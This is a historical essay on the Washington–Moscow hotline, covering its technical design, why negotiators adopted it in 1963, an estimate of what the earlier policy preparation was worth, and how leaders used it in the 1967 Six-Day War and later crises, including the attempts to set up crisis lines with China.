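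The reserve circuit was a sensible precaution. *The Washington-Moscow Hotline* reports that the cable was accidentally cut several times, once by a bulldozer driver near Copenhagen and once by a Finnish farmer with a plough. In December, the American drafters had doubted whether radio would be reliable enough before communications satellites came into use, which may be why the negotiators made radio the reserve.

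Moscow would write in Russian and Washington in English, so each terminal needed machines for the other side's alphabet. Each government agreed to supply its counterpart with four sets of teleprinters free of charge, along with tools, manuals and a year's worth of spare parts. The recipient had to translate each message, which took time, but its own specialists could work from the exact words the other leader had approved.

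The messages had to be encrypted, but neither government would show the other its own code machines, so both used a model that anyone could buy from a Norwegian manufacturer for about $1,000. The United States supplied four sets to the Soviet Union, which paid for them.

The machine used a method called the one-time tape. A teleprinter represents each character as a short row of ones and zeros, and the machine combined this row with an equally long row of random digits from a punched tape. Where the two digits matched, it sent a zero, and where they differed, it sent a one. If the character was 10110 and the tape had 01101, the machine sent 11011. The receiving machine had an identical tape and combined 11011 with 01101 to recover 10110. Someone who intercepted 11011 without the tape could not tell which character it stood for, because a different tape would give a different character. The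 method is unbreakable as long as the digits are truly random, the tapes stay secret and nobody uses a tape twice. The operators destroyed each tape after use.

The weakness of this system is that someone has to deliver the tapes beforehand. Each government made the tapes for its own outgoing messages and had to get copies to the other's terminal. Under the annex, tapes for the Moscow terminal went through the Soviet embassy in Washington, and tapes for the Washington terminal went through the American embassy in Moscow. Each government could therefore collect the other's tapes abroad and carry them home itself. *The Washington-Moscow Hotline* describes the opposite route, with each country sending its tapes to its own embassy in the other capital for delivery there. Both routes relied on the embassies, which the link was meant to bypass. The annex is the better authority on what the two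 sides agreed, though the practice may have been different.

The United States paid to lease the cable from Washington to London, and the Soviet Union paid for the section from Helsinki to Moscow. They split the cost of the London–Helsinki section equally. Each country paid for its own transmissions on the radio circuit.

Each government would name an agency to maintain the link, and the two agencies could agree on further instructions between themselves. In December, the American drafters had suggested periodic joint tests. The annex contains no timetable for them, so the agencies were left to settle the details of testing.

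### Why they chose text

The December paper compared ordinary telephone, radio and teletype. It warned that messages sent by telephone or radio could be misheard or mistranslated, and concluded that teletype "might, on balance, prove preferable". The same line could also carry voice if the two sides wanted it to. The paper also favored written advance notice of military movements, because it was more precise and easier to authenticate than spoken notice.

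In Pittsburgh, Foster gave a different reason for using a teletype. News reports had imagined a purple telephone on the desks of Kennedy and Khrushchev, but he thought the two leaders did not necessarily need instant personal contact. He thought it mattered that responsible officials, and the leaders when necessary, could reach each other as fast as technology allowed. A teletype in a command centre suited this better than a telephone, because the staff could pass a message to the people who needed it and add what the military knew about the situation.

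Foster also mentioned that Kennedy had recently suggested teletype. Five months earlier, in July, the president had told reporters that communications were not the problem.

Other reasons were the difficulty of encrypting speech and the worry that a leader might say something rash. None of the reasons seems to have been decisive alone, but they all favored written messages over speech, and the only real drawback was a delay of some minutes for typing and translation.

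### What they left open

The memorandum did not define "emergency", and only the Americans had stated publicly how they thought the link should be used. The December paper's examples included a fast-moving military crisis and "a sudden change in the military situation". The State Department's later account of the negotiations omits the second example, which would cover an accident or a stray aircraft even when there was no crisis.

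The agreement did not include the American view, so Moscow never had to accept it. A precise definition would probably have taken months to negotiate and might have made a leader hesitate in a case the drafters had not foreseen.

The memorandum obliges each government to deliver the other leader's messages, but it does not require a reply. It also contains no promise to consult allies and no end date for the arrangement. Both treaty drafts of 1962 had included the secretary-general of the United Nations. By December the Americans proposed only that governments might choose to notify him when they used the link in an emergency, and the memorandum does not mention him.

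### The opening of the link

The two governments needed ten weeks to put the agreement into effect. They had little to invent, since the teleprinters and cipher machines were existing models and the first transatlantic telephone cable was already in service. The American teleprinters left for Moscow on 13 July on the plane of Averell Harriman, the diplomat Kennedy was sending to negotiate the test ban. The Soviet machines, built in an East German factory, reached Washington on 20 August.

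The link officially opened on 30 August. Washington sent the sentence about the quick brown fox that jumps over the lazy dog, followed by the ten digits. The sentence contains every letter of the English alphabet, so the operators in Moscow could see at once whether any character printed wrongly. They sent back a poetic description of the sun setting over Moscow. *The Washington-Moscow Hotline* calls these the first test messages, but they were probably only the first of the official service. *Moscow-Washington Hot Line Up and Running*, which retells the news of 26 August 1963, says the two capitals exchanged tests and declared the line in working order that day.

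Each side chose where to put its own terminal. The Americans put theirs in the National Military Command Center at the Pentagon, as they had suggested in December, because its staff were in constant contact with the president and other senior officials. Choosing the Pentagon settled the old question of whether the line should end at the White House or the State Department. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, learned only in June 1967 that the hotline ended at the Pentagon, and he had it extended to the White House.

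The location of the Soviet terminal is less certain. In August 1963 Soviet sources said it was in the Kremlin, near Khrushchev's office, and copies of messages would follow him wherever he went. His successor, Leonid Brezhnev, later told American journalists that the terminal was across Red Square in the Communist Party's headquarters.

Civilians staffed the link in Moscow, and military personnel staffed it in Washington. *The Washington-Moscow Hotline* describes six two-person teams at the Pentagon working eight-hour shifts, led by an officer titled Presidential Translator, though this arrangement may date from after 1963. The teams normally answered to the officer in charge of the command centre, but when a real message arrived from Moscow, they locked the terminal room and took orders directly from the president.

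## What made the proposal ready, and how much did the preparation matter?

The hotline opened 306 days after Khrushchev announced on the radio that he would withdraw his missiles from Cuba. The Americans spent 45 of those days preparing their offer and the next 114 waiting for a Soviet answer. The two governments then negotiated for 76 days and built the link in 71. This was very fast compared with general disarmament talks. A common explanation is that the idea was ready when the crisis came. This explanation deserves some suspicion because it appeals to people who write proposals.

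### Policy windows, ideas lying around and expert communities

The political scientist John Kingdon gave the best-known explanation of why governments suddenly adopt ideas they have ignored for years. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) summarises it. Officials come to see a situation as a problem, specialists work out proposals, and elections or changes in public mood alter what is politically possible. These three processes happen more or less independently. A *policy window* is a short period when they coincide and a ready proposal can be adopted.

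Specialists keep proposals alive between windows. Kingdon compared their world to the primeval soup in which life began. He describes a long process of "softening up", in which people float an idea, draft it, amend it after criticism and float it again, in a passage reproduced in the University of Utah's *Garbage Can*. This can take years, but political attention moves much faster, as Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out, so someone who starts looking for a solution after a crisis may finish when nobody is interested any more.

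The hotline fits this account well. Schelling's articles, Gorkin's open letter, McGhee's memorandum and the treaty clauses of 1962 look very much like softening up. The crisis then made slow communication a problem that leaders, including Kennedy, cared about.

Kingdon's account does not fully explain why neither the tank confrontation in Berlin in October 1961 nor the relay station failure a month later produced a link, although McGhee had already written his memorandum. Signé cites a finding by the political scientist Thomas Birkland that whether a shocking event opens a window depends partly on how clear the causes and harms are and whether organized groups are ready to act. The Berlin confrontation had no obvious connection to slow messages, and ACDA was only a month old. In October 1962, by contrast, Kennedy and Khrushchev, who could order a link, had both resorted to public broadcasts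 to reach each other.

But Kingdon was explaining the US federal government, and the hotline also needed a window in Moscow. There is hardly any evidence about how the Soviet leaders reached their decision. The account is also flexible enough to fit almost any outcome. If Moscow had refused in April 1963, someone could just as easily have said that the window had closed.

The economist Milton Friedman wrote in his preface to the 1982 edition of *Capitalism and Freedom* that only a crisis, real or perceived, produces real change, and that when one occurs, "the actions that are taken depend on the ideas that are lying around". *Milton Friedman on the import of crises* (Economic Sociology & Political Economy, 2023) quotes the passage. Friedman thought that people like him should develop alternatives and keep them available until the politically impossible became inevitable.

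There is good evidence that the hotline proposal already existed before the crisis. During the crisis, Bundy requested a paper on possible negotiations, which paired direct communication facilities with exchanges of military observers. The American treaty outline of April had contained a very similar pair, and the officials probably took both measures from it. The December working paper drew on the same outline.

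Friedman's "only" is too strong. Miller lists Soviet hotlines with France in 1966 and Britain in 1967, and neither followed a crisis like the one over Cuba. Friedman's remark also does not explain why governments adopted only one of the six ideas in the working paper.

Emanuel Adler (1992) was more interested in where such ideas come from. In *The Emergence of Cooperation*, he treats American arms control experts as an *epistemic community*, a network of people with recognised expertise who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards of evidence and a policy project. He describes them as several factions with common rivals. He argues that the American government chose their ideas as its basis for negotiation, that the ideas spread to the Soviet Union, and that both governments eventually built them into the 1972 treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles.

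Schelling, an arms control theorist who also chaired the panel that proposed a direct line, is the obvious link between this community and the hotline. Adler's account also helps explain how a cable came to count as arms control, which Kingdon and Friedman do not address. Someone first had to persuade officials that enemies could cooperate to prevent war without giving up weapons.

The account explains the rest of the story less well. Gorkin was a magazine editor with no claim to expertise, and he may have reached Khrushchev before any of the strategists did. Moscow had been worrying about surprise attack since 1954, so it did not need to learn about the problem from Americans. Adler probably explains why the hotline was proposed better than why it was adopted, and Kingdon is more useful on the timing.

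### Why the link was easy to accept

The link was cheap. The machines already existed, and in 1991 Desmond Ball, whom Miller quotes, called the costs of an improved hotline "virtually insignificant". The terms were also the same for both sides, including the exchange of teleprinters, so neither government could complain that the other had got the better bargain. The proposal's limited scope was part of its appeal. It required no inspection and no cuts in weapons, so generals had little reason to object. Kennedy's announcement called it "a limited but practical step forward".

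Any direct line between the two capitals would have had those advantages, but three others came from people's work. The link could be agreed separately from larger deals, but only after the Americans took it out of their disarmament plan in December 1962. Both governments already knew the idea because negotiators had put it into both draft treaties. It also had supporters in office, including Rusk, Thompson and the leadership of ACDA.

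ACDA's role is easiest to see in a parallel case, the nuclear test ban. James Goodby, who worked on the ban at the agency from 1961 to 1963, recalls in *The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961–63* that in the summer of 1962, when the talks were stuck on inspection, ACDA drafted a treaty that left out underground tests. Hardly anyone expected Moscow to accept it. The United States and Britain proposed it on 27 August, along with a full ban, and within a year they had signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that also left out underground tests.

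Goodby thinks that without ACDA the key decisions would probably have been delayed until Kennedy's expected second term. The larger departments had other priorities. Rusk wanted a declaration against spreading nuclear weapons, and his planners were busy with a proposed NATO nuclear fleet. Goodby worked for ACDA and so has a reason to think well of it, but the timing supports his view, because the draft was put forward before anyone in Washington knew about the missiles in Cuba.

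Because of ACDA, the hotline idea no longer depended on one persistent official. McGhee had pushed it in 1961 from a planning job that he soon left. By late 1962 ACDA, which had its own scientists and diplomats and a director who advised the president, had the subject among its regular duties. Kennedy had also come round to negotiating issues separately, the tactic that made the link possible. On 28 March 1963 he wrote to Macmillan about the test ban, "I dislike the thought of tying one difficult problem to another". Eight days later Moscow accepted the link without tying it to other measures.

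### Prepared measures that failed in 1963

The working paper proposed five other measures alongside the hotline. They had the same drafters, appeared in the same document and followed the same crisis, so preparation and timing cannot explain why the hotline succeeded and the others did not. The table compares the hotline with two of those measures, and also with the limited test ban and a later proposal for a line between Washington and Beijing. All five proposals in the table were cheap by military standards and put the same duties on both sides, and each could be adopted on its own.

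| | Direct link | Advance notice of military activity | Observation posts | Limited test ban | Washington–Beijing link in 1971 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign observers on home soil | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Limits on weapons or tests | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Regular disclosure of military activity | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Both governments had already supported something similar | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
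| Followed a recent crisis between the two | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Agreement | June 1963 | Partial, 1971 | None | August 1963 | 1998 |

Inspection seems to have been the most important obstacle to agreement. In 1963 Washington and Moscow failed to agree on anything that would have put foreign observers on Soviet soil, whether observation posts, military missions or a full test ban. It helped if a proposal required no military concessions, but this was not essential, because the two governments agreed to the limited test ban even though it restricted weapons development.

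Advance notice of major military movements needed no inspectors and cost almost nothing, and Moscow had included it in its own amendments of July 1962, but the proposal still failed. The most likely reason is that it would have required each country's armed forces to tell the enemy about their plans month after month. The hotline required nothing of them until a leader chose to send a message, which was an advantage separate from its low cost, its symmetry and its not needing inspection.

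In 1971 the two governments did agree to give notice of some missile launches. The opportunity came from the ongoing strategic arms talks, not from a new crisis. According to the Federation of American Scientists, negotiators in those talks set up one working group on accidents and a similar one on improving the hotline, and the two agreements came out together.

### A hotline to Beijing, 1971 to 1998

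In March 1971 ACDA sent Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, a paper on arms control talks with China. One of its proposals was a hotline between Washington and Beijing. According to a summary written for Kissinger, which Miller quotes, the Chinese "could easily accept this proposal" without attaching political conditions, though Moscow might take a gloomy view of it.

The proposal made no progress. In *The PRC and Arms Control* (1971), John Holdridge of the National Security Council staff reminded Kissinger that participants in a council meeting on 25 March had not considered ACDA's ideas urgent. Holdridge objected to several of them but not to the hotline. The State Department, the Defense Department and the CIA put the hotline in the second of three groups of options, behind unofficial meetings and an exchange of information on nuclear safeguards.

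Kissinger did offer Beijing a hotline in November 1973, but it was meant to help China against a Soviet attack, not to keep China and the United States from fighting each other. In a conversation that the National Security Archive reproduces, he told Premier Zhou Enlai that the United States could use it to pass on warnings from its satellites within minutes.

The American and Chinese leaders did not get a hotline for another quarter of a century. In March 1996 China fired missiles near Taiwan, and the United States sent two naval battle groups. The next year President Clinton and President Jiang Zemin agreed at a summit to set up a hotline, according to a transcript from the USC US-China Institute. China's Foreign Ministry says the two countries' foreign ministers signed the agreement during a visit to Beijing that began on 29 April 1998. Clinton made the first call on 25 May, speaking with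 Jiang for 40 minutes about South Asia, where India had just tested nuclear weapons. The Christian Science Monitor's *Clinton to China* said such a call would have been unthinkable two years earlier.

There is little evidence that the 1996 Taiwan crisis led Beijing to accept a hotline in the way the Cuban crisis led Washington and Moscow to. News of Beijing's line with Washington came in the same week of spring 1998 as news of a line between Jiang and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin. The Russian line was the first to connect the Chinese leadership with any foreign leader, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese-Russian Hotline Established* (1998). The timing suggests that Beijing had changed its mind about hotlines in general, and not only about the danger of a war over Taiwan. Although Beijing agreed to a line with Washington, War on the Rocks reports that it rarely uses its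 crisis links with Washington during crises.

The idea of a hotline was already familiar in 1971. The one with Moscow had been running for almost eight years, and American officials could have copied its design, but there was no sense of urgency in Washington and no willing partner in Beijing. The ACDA paper probably contributed nothing to the agreement 27 years later, because by then every foreign ministry knew what a hotline was. The case therefore clearly shows that preparation is not enough, but it is much weaker evidence on whether preparation was needed in 1963, when no working example existed.

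### Could the crisis have produced the hotline by itself?

There is a strong case that the preparation mattered little. A direct line is about as simple as an arms control measure can be. Schelling, Gorkin and Gerard Smith all seem to have thought of it within a few years of one another, a thriller writer put one in a novel, and a reporter asked the president about it at a press conference. Kennedy had heard the arguments and was unmoved until October 1962. Kingdon's account warns of delay when a crisis arrives and specialists have nothing to offer, but that is less of a worry for a proposal that an official could sketch in an afternoon.

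Even if McCloy's panel had never met, somebody in Washington would almost certainly have suggested a direct line by the end of 1962. It is harder to say what would have happened to the suggestion.

Without the earlier preparation, the proposed hotline would probably have been a telephone, which all the early advocates had asked for. While negotiating, officials would then have had to discover the problems with a telephone that the CIA's analysts had listed in April 1961.

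This was not clearly a gain from preparation, because none of the papers written before the crisis proposed text. The teletype appears in December 1962, and there is no evidence that its advocates had read the CIA's memorandum. They may have thought of it themselves in a few weeks. A proposal is *fully prepared* if people have worked out its purpose, form and main objections before the event that leads to its adoption. By that standard the hotline was only partly prepared. Its purpose was clear and its critics had made their case, but everyone had the wrong design in mind.

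Soviet familiarity with the idea is more likely to have mattered. The Soviet draft treaty already had a clause on communications, so in April 1963 Moscow had to change its mind only about when to act on it, and could present the decision as consistent with its own policy. This may have helped, though Moscow still did not answer quickly.

Speed also mattered because the two leaders who had been through the crisis did not stay in office long. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963, twelve weeks after the link opened, and Khrushchev's colleagues removed him on 14 October 1964. A three-month delay would have left the link to Lyndon Johnson, and a fourteen-month delay would have left it to two leaders who had not exchanged letters during the crisis.

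The preparation was decisive only if a delay would have killed the proposal, and it probably would not have. Khrushchev's successors were willing to set up links with Paris and London in 1966 and 1967, though by then they had a working model. The earliest crisis use that Miller describes was in June 1967, during the Arab–Israeli war, so a link that opened in 1965 would have been in time. An earlier start was still worth having, because nobody could know in 1963 that the next few years would pass without a crisis in which the link was needed.

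A reasonable guess is that the earlier work raised the probability of a link between the two countries by 1967 from about 0.75 to about 0.9. Someone who gives more weight to the idea's simplicity could put the first figure much closer to 0.9.

### What preparing was worth

Multiplying these guesses gives an estimate of the value of preparing a proposal: the chance that an opportunity to adopt it arises, times how much preparation raises the chance of adoption, times the benefit if governments adopt it.

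This example uses invented numbers to show the choice facing someone in 1958 who is deciding whether to pay for work on a direct link. It assumes that the chance of a suitable window within ten years is 0.5, that a working link lowers the chance of nuclear war by 1 in 1,000 over its lifetime, and that such a war would kill 100 million people. A working link would then save 100,000 lives on average. The rows differ only in their view of the preparation.

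| View of the preparation | Chance of adoption in a window, without and with it | Added chance of a link | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The crisis was nearly enough | 0.88 and 0.90 | 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01 | 1,000 |
| Preparation helped | 0.75 and 0.90 | 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075 | 7,500 |
| Preparation was essential | 0.30 and 0.90 | 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.30 | 30,000 |

If the work took twenty person-years, even the sceptic's estimate in the top row, 1,000 lives, comes to 50 lives saved per person-year. So someone could think the preparation hardly mattered and still think it was worth doing. But the result depends heavily on how much the link lowers the chance of war. If the reduction is 1 in a million, the sceptic's estimate falls from 1,000 lives to one.

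The formula also omits the benefit of getting the link sooner. If the link's benefit is spread evenly over fifty years, having it one year earlier lowers the chance of war by 1 in 50,000. With a 0.5 chance of a window and a 0.9 chance of adoption, that extra year saves an expected 900 lives, nearly as many as the sceptic's whole estimate.

A funder rarely pays for all the preparation behind a proposal. In 1961 a strategist, a journalist and several officials were already pushing for a direct line, and the proposal would probably have survived if any one of them had dropped out. An extra person would have added more by working on something the others had neglected, such as whether to use text or how to separate the line from a disarmament treaty.

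One cannot estimate the probabilities in the table from the hotline, which people study because it succeeded. Cairney and Zahariadis warn that most windows of opportunity close before anyone can use them. A proper estimate would require a list of prepared proposals drawn up without knowing which would succeed. The December working paper is such a list, but it has only six measures. Governments adopted one within a year and part of another within nine years.

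That is far from 0.9, which makes sense only if you already know that the link was the easy one. A funder in 1958 did not know this. The experts who met in Geneva that year were working on inspection, which then looked like the serious subject, and a funder who followed their lead would have paid for observation posts.

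## How have hotlines performed in real crises?

For almost four years the hotline carried little besides tests and New Year's greetings, which were exchanged annually according to The Liberty Incident, a website about an American ship attacked in 1967. The State Department's *Editorial Note* dates the first substantive message to 5 June 1967, the day the Six-Day War began. Moscow armed Egypt and Syria and Washington backed Israel, so each had reason to fear being drawn into a war with the other.

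Washington has released the full exchange. When Simon and Simon studied it in 2017, it was still the only hotline correspondence that scholars could easily read, so much of what we know about hotlines in a crisis comes from the Six-Day War of June 1967.

### Three weeks of silence

On 12 May 1967 the Soviet leadership sent Egypt a false report that Israel was massing troops on the Syrian border. Egypt expelled United Nations peacekeepers from the Sinai peninsula and then closed the Straits of Tiran, Israel's outlet to the Red Sea. Israel considered the closure an act of war.

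Neither government used the hotline in the weeks when a joint effort had the best chance of preventing the war. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, and President Johnson wrote to each other through their embassies on 27 and 28 May, but Kosygin never answered Johnson's appeal for parallel action. Simon and Simon see the silence as a sign that Moscow was not working very hard for peace, though Johnson also had a terminal and did not use it.

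Kosygin seems to have expected to need it. Before the fighting started he inspected the Soviet machine and asked how it worked.

### The first two days

Soviet Premier Alexei Kosygin's first hotline message during the Six-Day War left Moscow at 7:47 a.m. Washington time on 5 June 1967, about six hours after the war began. President Johnson answered within about an hour. During the Cuban crisis, Khrushchev's long letter had taken more than eleven hours to reach Washington.

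Llewellyn Thompson, by then ambassador in Moscow again, was in the White House Situation Room for the exchange. Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration*, a reprint of State Department documents, includes his recollections. Thompson recalled that the Soviet side asked more than once when Johnson would be at the machine. The American operators didn't know how to address a Soviet premier, so they asked the operators in Moscow, who told them "Comrade Kosygin". Johnson's first message used that address, and the Russians wondered whether he was making fun of them.

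Kosygin had written that the great powers had a duty to end the fighting and that Washington should restrain Israel. In 2017 Simon and Simon argued that he was probably stalling with a text drafted before the war. The message mentioned fighting only between Israel and Egypt, although Syria and Jordan had been involved for hours, and nothing in it was too urgent to wait a few more hours. In 2020 Simon and Simon interpreted the same message much more favorably, as a sign that Kosygin had stopped threatening Johnson and begun to cooperate.

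The theory about delay is harder to accept. By the time the message left, the Soviet embassy in Cairo had known for hours that the Egyptian air force was wrecked, so more time would mostly have helped Israel. The Politburo, the Soviet Union's top decision-making body, may have sent an old text without noticing that it was out of date.

Over the next day the link settled the dangerous question of whether American aircraft had joined the Israeli attack, as Soviet media were reporting. In *Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin*, sent on 6 June, Johnson objected that his government had only urged restraint, and added that Kosygin knew where the American carriers were. Moscow asked its ships in the Mediterranean, which reported that no American planes had taken part, and Soviet media dropped the accusation. Kosygin also told the Egyptian ambassador that he did not believe it, partly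 because Johnson had given his personal word.

This was the kind of message Schelling had recommended, one the recipient could check. American diplomats had already made the same complaint in Moscow, with little effect. But Kosygin never told Johnson what the Soviet ships had reported, and the Americans kept working to answer a charge that the Soviet leadership knew was false.

The hotline helped less with the negotiations at the United Nations. Kosygin could reach President Johnson in minutes, much faster than he could reach his own ambassador in New York, Nikolai Fedorenko. When the talks stalled late on 5 June, Fedorenko asked for a break to consult Moscow, where it was early morning and the Politburo had gone to bed. The Politburo had already decided to demand a ceasefire and an Israeli withdrawal, but about ten hours passed before Kosygin sent this demand to Johnson.

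By the next evening Fedorenko had accepted a ceasefire with no mention of withdrawal. Thompson thought the Americans would probably have agreed to include withdrawal if the Soviets had held out for it. He attributed the outcome to Moscow's "communications problem", which a faster line to Washington could not have fixed.

### The USS *Liberty*

On 8 June Israeli aircraft and torpedo boats attacked the USS *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, off the Egyptian coast. Israel soon apologized and called the attack a mistake, but the US Sixth Fleet had already ordered armed aircraft to the scene from two carriers. Soviet or Egyptian observers might have taken American warplanes flying towards Egypt as proof that the United States was entering the war.

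At 10:15 a.m. Washington time, Foy Kohler, now back at the State Department, telephoned the senior Soviet diplomat in Washington to explain the flight. At 11:17 Johnson sent a hotline message saying that Israeli forces had apparently torpedoed the ship in error, that the flight's "sole purpose" was to investigate, and that he hoped Kosygin would tell the proper parties. Kosygin replied at 12:20 that he had passed the message to President Nasser of Egypt. According to Simon and Simon, Kosygin first learned of the attack from Johnson's message, although his diplomat in Washington had known for an hour before it was sent.

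American officials were delighted. Secretary of State Rusk told senators the next day that they had used the link for its intended purpose, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *Senate Foreign Relations Committee Sessions*. Thompson recalled that it made a big impression on the Russians.

The times and orders in the Jewish Virtual Library documents show that the hotline's success was only partial. The fleet had planned to launch the aircraft at about 9:45 and had ordered them back at 10:40, 37 minutes before Johnson's message left. A Soviet commander who misread the flight would probably have done so before Kosygin heard about it. The pilots also had permission to destroy the attackers if necessary, so investigation was not quite their only purpose. Johnson's message reassured Kosygin and gave him something to tell Nasser, but it came too late to serve as a warning about the flight.

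### Kosygin's threat of 10 June

Israel had accepted the ceasefire in principle but kept fighting. On 9 June it invaded the Golan Heights in Syria, the ally Moscow cared about most. The next morning the two leaders exchanged six messages in a little over three hours.

| Sent, Washington time | From | Main points |
|---|---|---|
| 8:48 a.m. | Kosygin | If Israel does not stop within hours, the Soviet Union will act alone, if necessary with military force |
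| 9:39 a.m. | Johnson | Israel has promised to stop and believes the firing is over; he hopes Moscow is pressing Syria too |
| 9:44 a.m. | Kosygin | This is wrong: Israel is advancing towards Damascus |
| 10:58 a.m. | Johnson | Israel denies any advance on Damascus and has accepted UN arrangements; has Moscow spoken to Syria? |
| 11:31 a.m. | Kosygin | He has just contacted Damascus, which reports continued fighting near Kuneitra |
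| 11:58 a.m. | Johnson | The fighting now seems to be ending |

When the first message arrived, Thompson checked that the Russian text contained the word "military". On a telephone call, he would have had to rely on what an interpreter heard. In Saunders's *Memorandum for the Record*, CIA director Richard Helms recalled that people in the Situation Room spoke in the lowest voices he had ever heard at such a meeting.

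Some of those present worried that a polite answer would look like backing down. While Johnson was briefly out of the room, McNamara suggested turning the Sixth Fleet towards the eastern Mediterranean. Helms pointed out that the Soviet submarines following the fleet would report the change of course at once. Johnson approved the move when he came back, and McNamara telephoned the order.

Johnson's hotline replies, however, were calm and contained no threat. He used the ships to send a warning without putting a counter-ultimatum in writing.

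The fleet probably had little effect on Kosygin. The written order is timed at 11:22 a.m., after four of the six messages had been sent. It described the move as precautionary and set a moderate speed. McNamara's telephone call may have started the ships moving earlier, but Simon and Simon conclude that the order reached the fleet too late to influence Moscow.

Simon and Simon call Kosygin's threat reckless, whether or not he meant it, but think the gamble succeeded because it saved his allies from further losses. It is hard to say how much the threat achieved. Washington did press Israel harder that morning. A senior American official told the Israeli ambassador that Washington had passed Israel's assurances on to Moscow and that the assurances had better be true. But Israel had already taken most of what it wanted, and the American ambassador in Tel Aviv reported that the Israelis had decided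 to stop before he received instructions to repeat this warning.

Throughout the morning Johnson knew less about the battle than Kosygin did. The United States no longer had an embassy in Damascus, and Johnson was passing on what Israel told him. Miller points out that a president who seems uninformed or dishonest does not build confidence, and a fast link lets him give that impression sooner.

### Did the link move too fast?

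Simon and Simon conclude that Moscow used the hotline to reassure, to hide its intentions and gain time, to state negotiating positions, to assign blame and to threaten. They think the Soviet leaders saw it as one diplomatic tool among many. Two weeks after the war, Johnson proposed yearly summits, and Kosygin answered that Johnson could use the hotline whenever he wanted to talk.

They also argue that the link's speed can leave leaders without information from slower sources. On 10 June a KGB officer had instructions to sound out an American official over lunch about what Washington would do if Soviet forces intervened. The lunch took place too late to be useful, and if the exchange between the leaders had gone badly, Moscow would have had to decide what to do without the answer.

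The example is a good one, but the hotline was only partly to blame. Kosygin was in a hurry because he believed that Israeli tanks were heading for Damascus, and he probably would not have waited for a report of a lunch. The slower sources were also sometimes quick. Thompson recalled that the officials in the room in Washington learned of Israel's agreement with the UN from the televised session of the Security Council. McGeorge Bundy, whom Johnson had called back to help with the crisis, wrote the news into the 10:58 message.

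### Later uses

The Six-Day War was the first of eleven known occasions during the Cold War when either side used the hotline. The next was in 1971, during the war between India and Pakistan. Henry Kissinger wrote in his memoirs, which Miller quotes, that he and an aide drafted a hotline message to Moscow "to keep up the pressure". In 1979 President Carter used the link to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and he later called the message the toughest of his presidency.

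The Arab–Israeli war of October 1973 is better documented. Brezhnev and Nixon sent each other thirty messages that month, but only eight went over the hotline, because ordinary diplomatic channels were by then faster. Brezhnev first used the hotline on 23 October, to complain that Israel had broken a ceasefire he had just negotiated with Kissinger. The next day, he sent the most dangerous message of the crisis outside the hotline, threatening to send Soviet troops to the Middle East unilaterally, and the United States raised the alert level of its forces. Brezhnev used the hotline again two days later, without further threats.

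Simon and Simon think this pattern explains why leaders kept a link that was no longer especially fast. In their view, a leader who chooses the hotline invites the other to act for a few days as though they trusted each other. The invitation works only if both leaders see a crisis and keep the messages private, and it is most useful when they do not trust each other personally. This fits Brezhnev's return to the hotline when he had lost confidence in Nixon and objected to Nixon's public remarks about his letters.

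This explanation fits Kosygin's threat of 10 June much less well, and Kissinger's 1971 message hardly at all. The two wars were also chosen partly because both crises ended well, as the article acknowledges. A more modest explanation is that leaders use the hotline to show that a message is important, which could make either a reassurance or a threat more convincing.

### Satellites, fax and email

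Ploughs and bulldozers kept cutting the hotline's cable, so in the first upgrade, agreed in September 1971, the two governments added two satellite circuits, one through the Western Intelsat system and one through Soviet Molniya satellites. Under FAS's *Annex to the Agreement Between the United States of America*, each country could also have several terminals, with only one connected at a time. The satellites took over from the cable in 1978.

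President Reagan proposed adding fax machines in May 1983. The governments agreed in July 1984, and the machines were working in 1986. Aerospace Corporation's *Agreement Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* explains that they allowed leaders to communicate much faster than by teletype and to send maps and charts. A map might have helped on 10 June 1967, when the two leaders disagreed about where the Israeli army was. Since January 2008 the link has also carried email.

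These changes made the link faster and less likely to fail in peacetime, but did much less to help it survive a war. Having several terminals helped, but the 1971 agreement required each country to build only one ground station for the other's satellite system. In 1983 a Harvard group, which Miller cites, warned that the hotline might not survive "any but the most limited nuclear exchange".

### An office instead of an emergency line

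In 1984 Schelling complained that so little had followed the hotline. He wanted regular exchanges of reassuring information and better arrangements for summits at short notice. His complaint was largely fair, though a little hard on the diplomats, since the U.S. and Soviet navies had agreed in 1972 on how to handle dangerous encounters at sea.

The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers followed three years later. William Ury and others had argued for an institution devoted to preventing nuclear war, which Ury wanted the two countries to run jointly. Instead, each country set up its own office, with a permanent connection between the two.

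The centres serve the same purpose as the hotline but work very differently. The hotline is for leaders, who may not use it for years, so a leader who receives a message on it knows that something is wrong. The centres have permanent staff who exchange messages all the time, mostly routine notices required by arms control agreements, such as announcements of missile tests.

Routine use lets staff find faults in the equipment and in their own procedures before an emergency, and they would already know how to address a premier. Notices sent in advance can also prevent an alarm that a hotline could only explain afterwards. The weakness is that the centres depend on other agreements for notices to send. In February 2023, Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, and stopped sending most of the notices the treaty required.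 It said it would still announce missile launches under a 1988 agreement. New START expired in February 2026.

The presidential link still exists. President Obama reportedly used it in 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election. In November 2024 the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said the American and Russian presidents had a secure line that could also carry video, but were not using it at the time.

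### Calls that nobody answered

In each case above, the other side at least received the message. The United States has had more trouble reaching China. On 1 April 2001, an American EP-3 surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane landed on Hainan, where China held its crew of 24 for eleven days. Although the two presidents had had a hotline for almost three years, the American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, needed about twelve hours to reach a senior Chinese official.

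On 4 February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Lloyd Austin, the secretary of defense, immediately asked for a secure call with his Chinese counterpart, but China refused. Kurt Campbell, a senior White House official for Asia, had complained in 2021 that crisis lines to China had rung for hours in an empty room.

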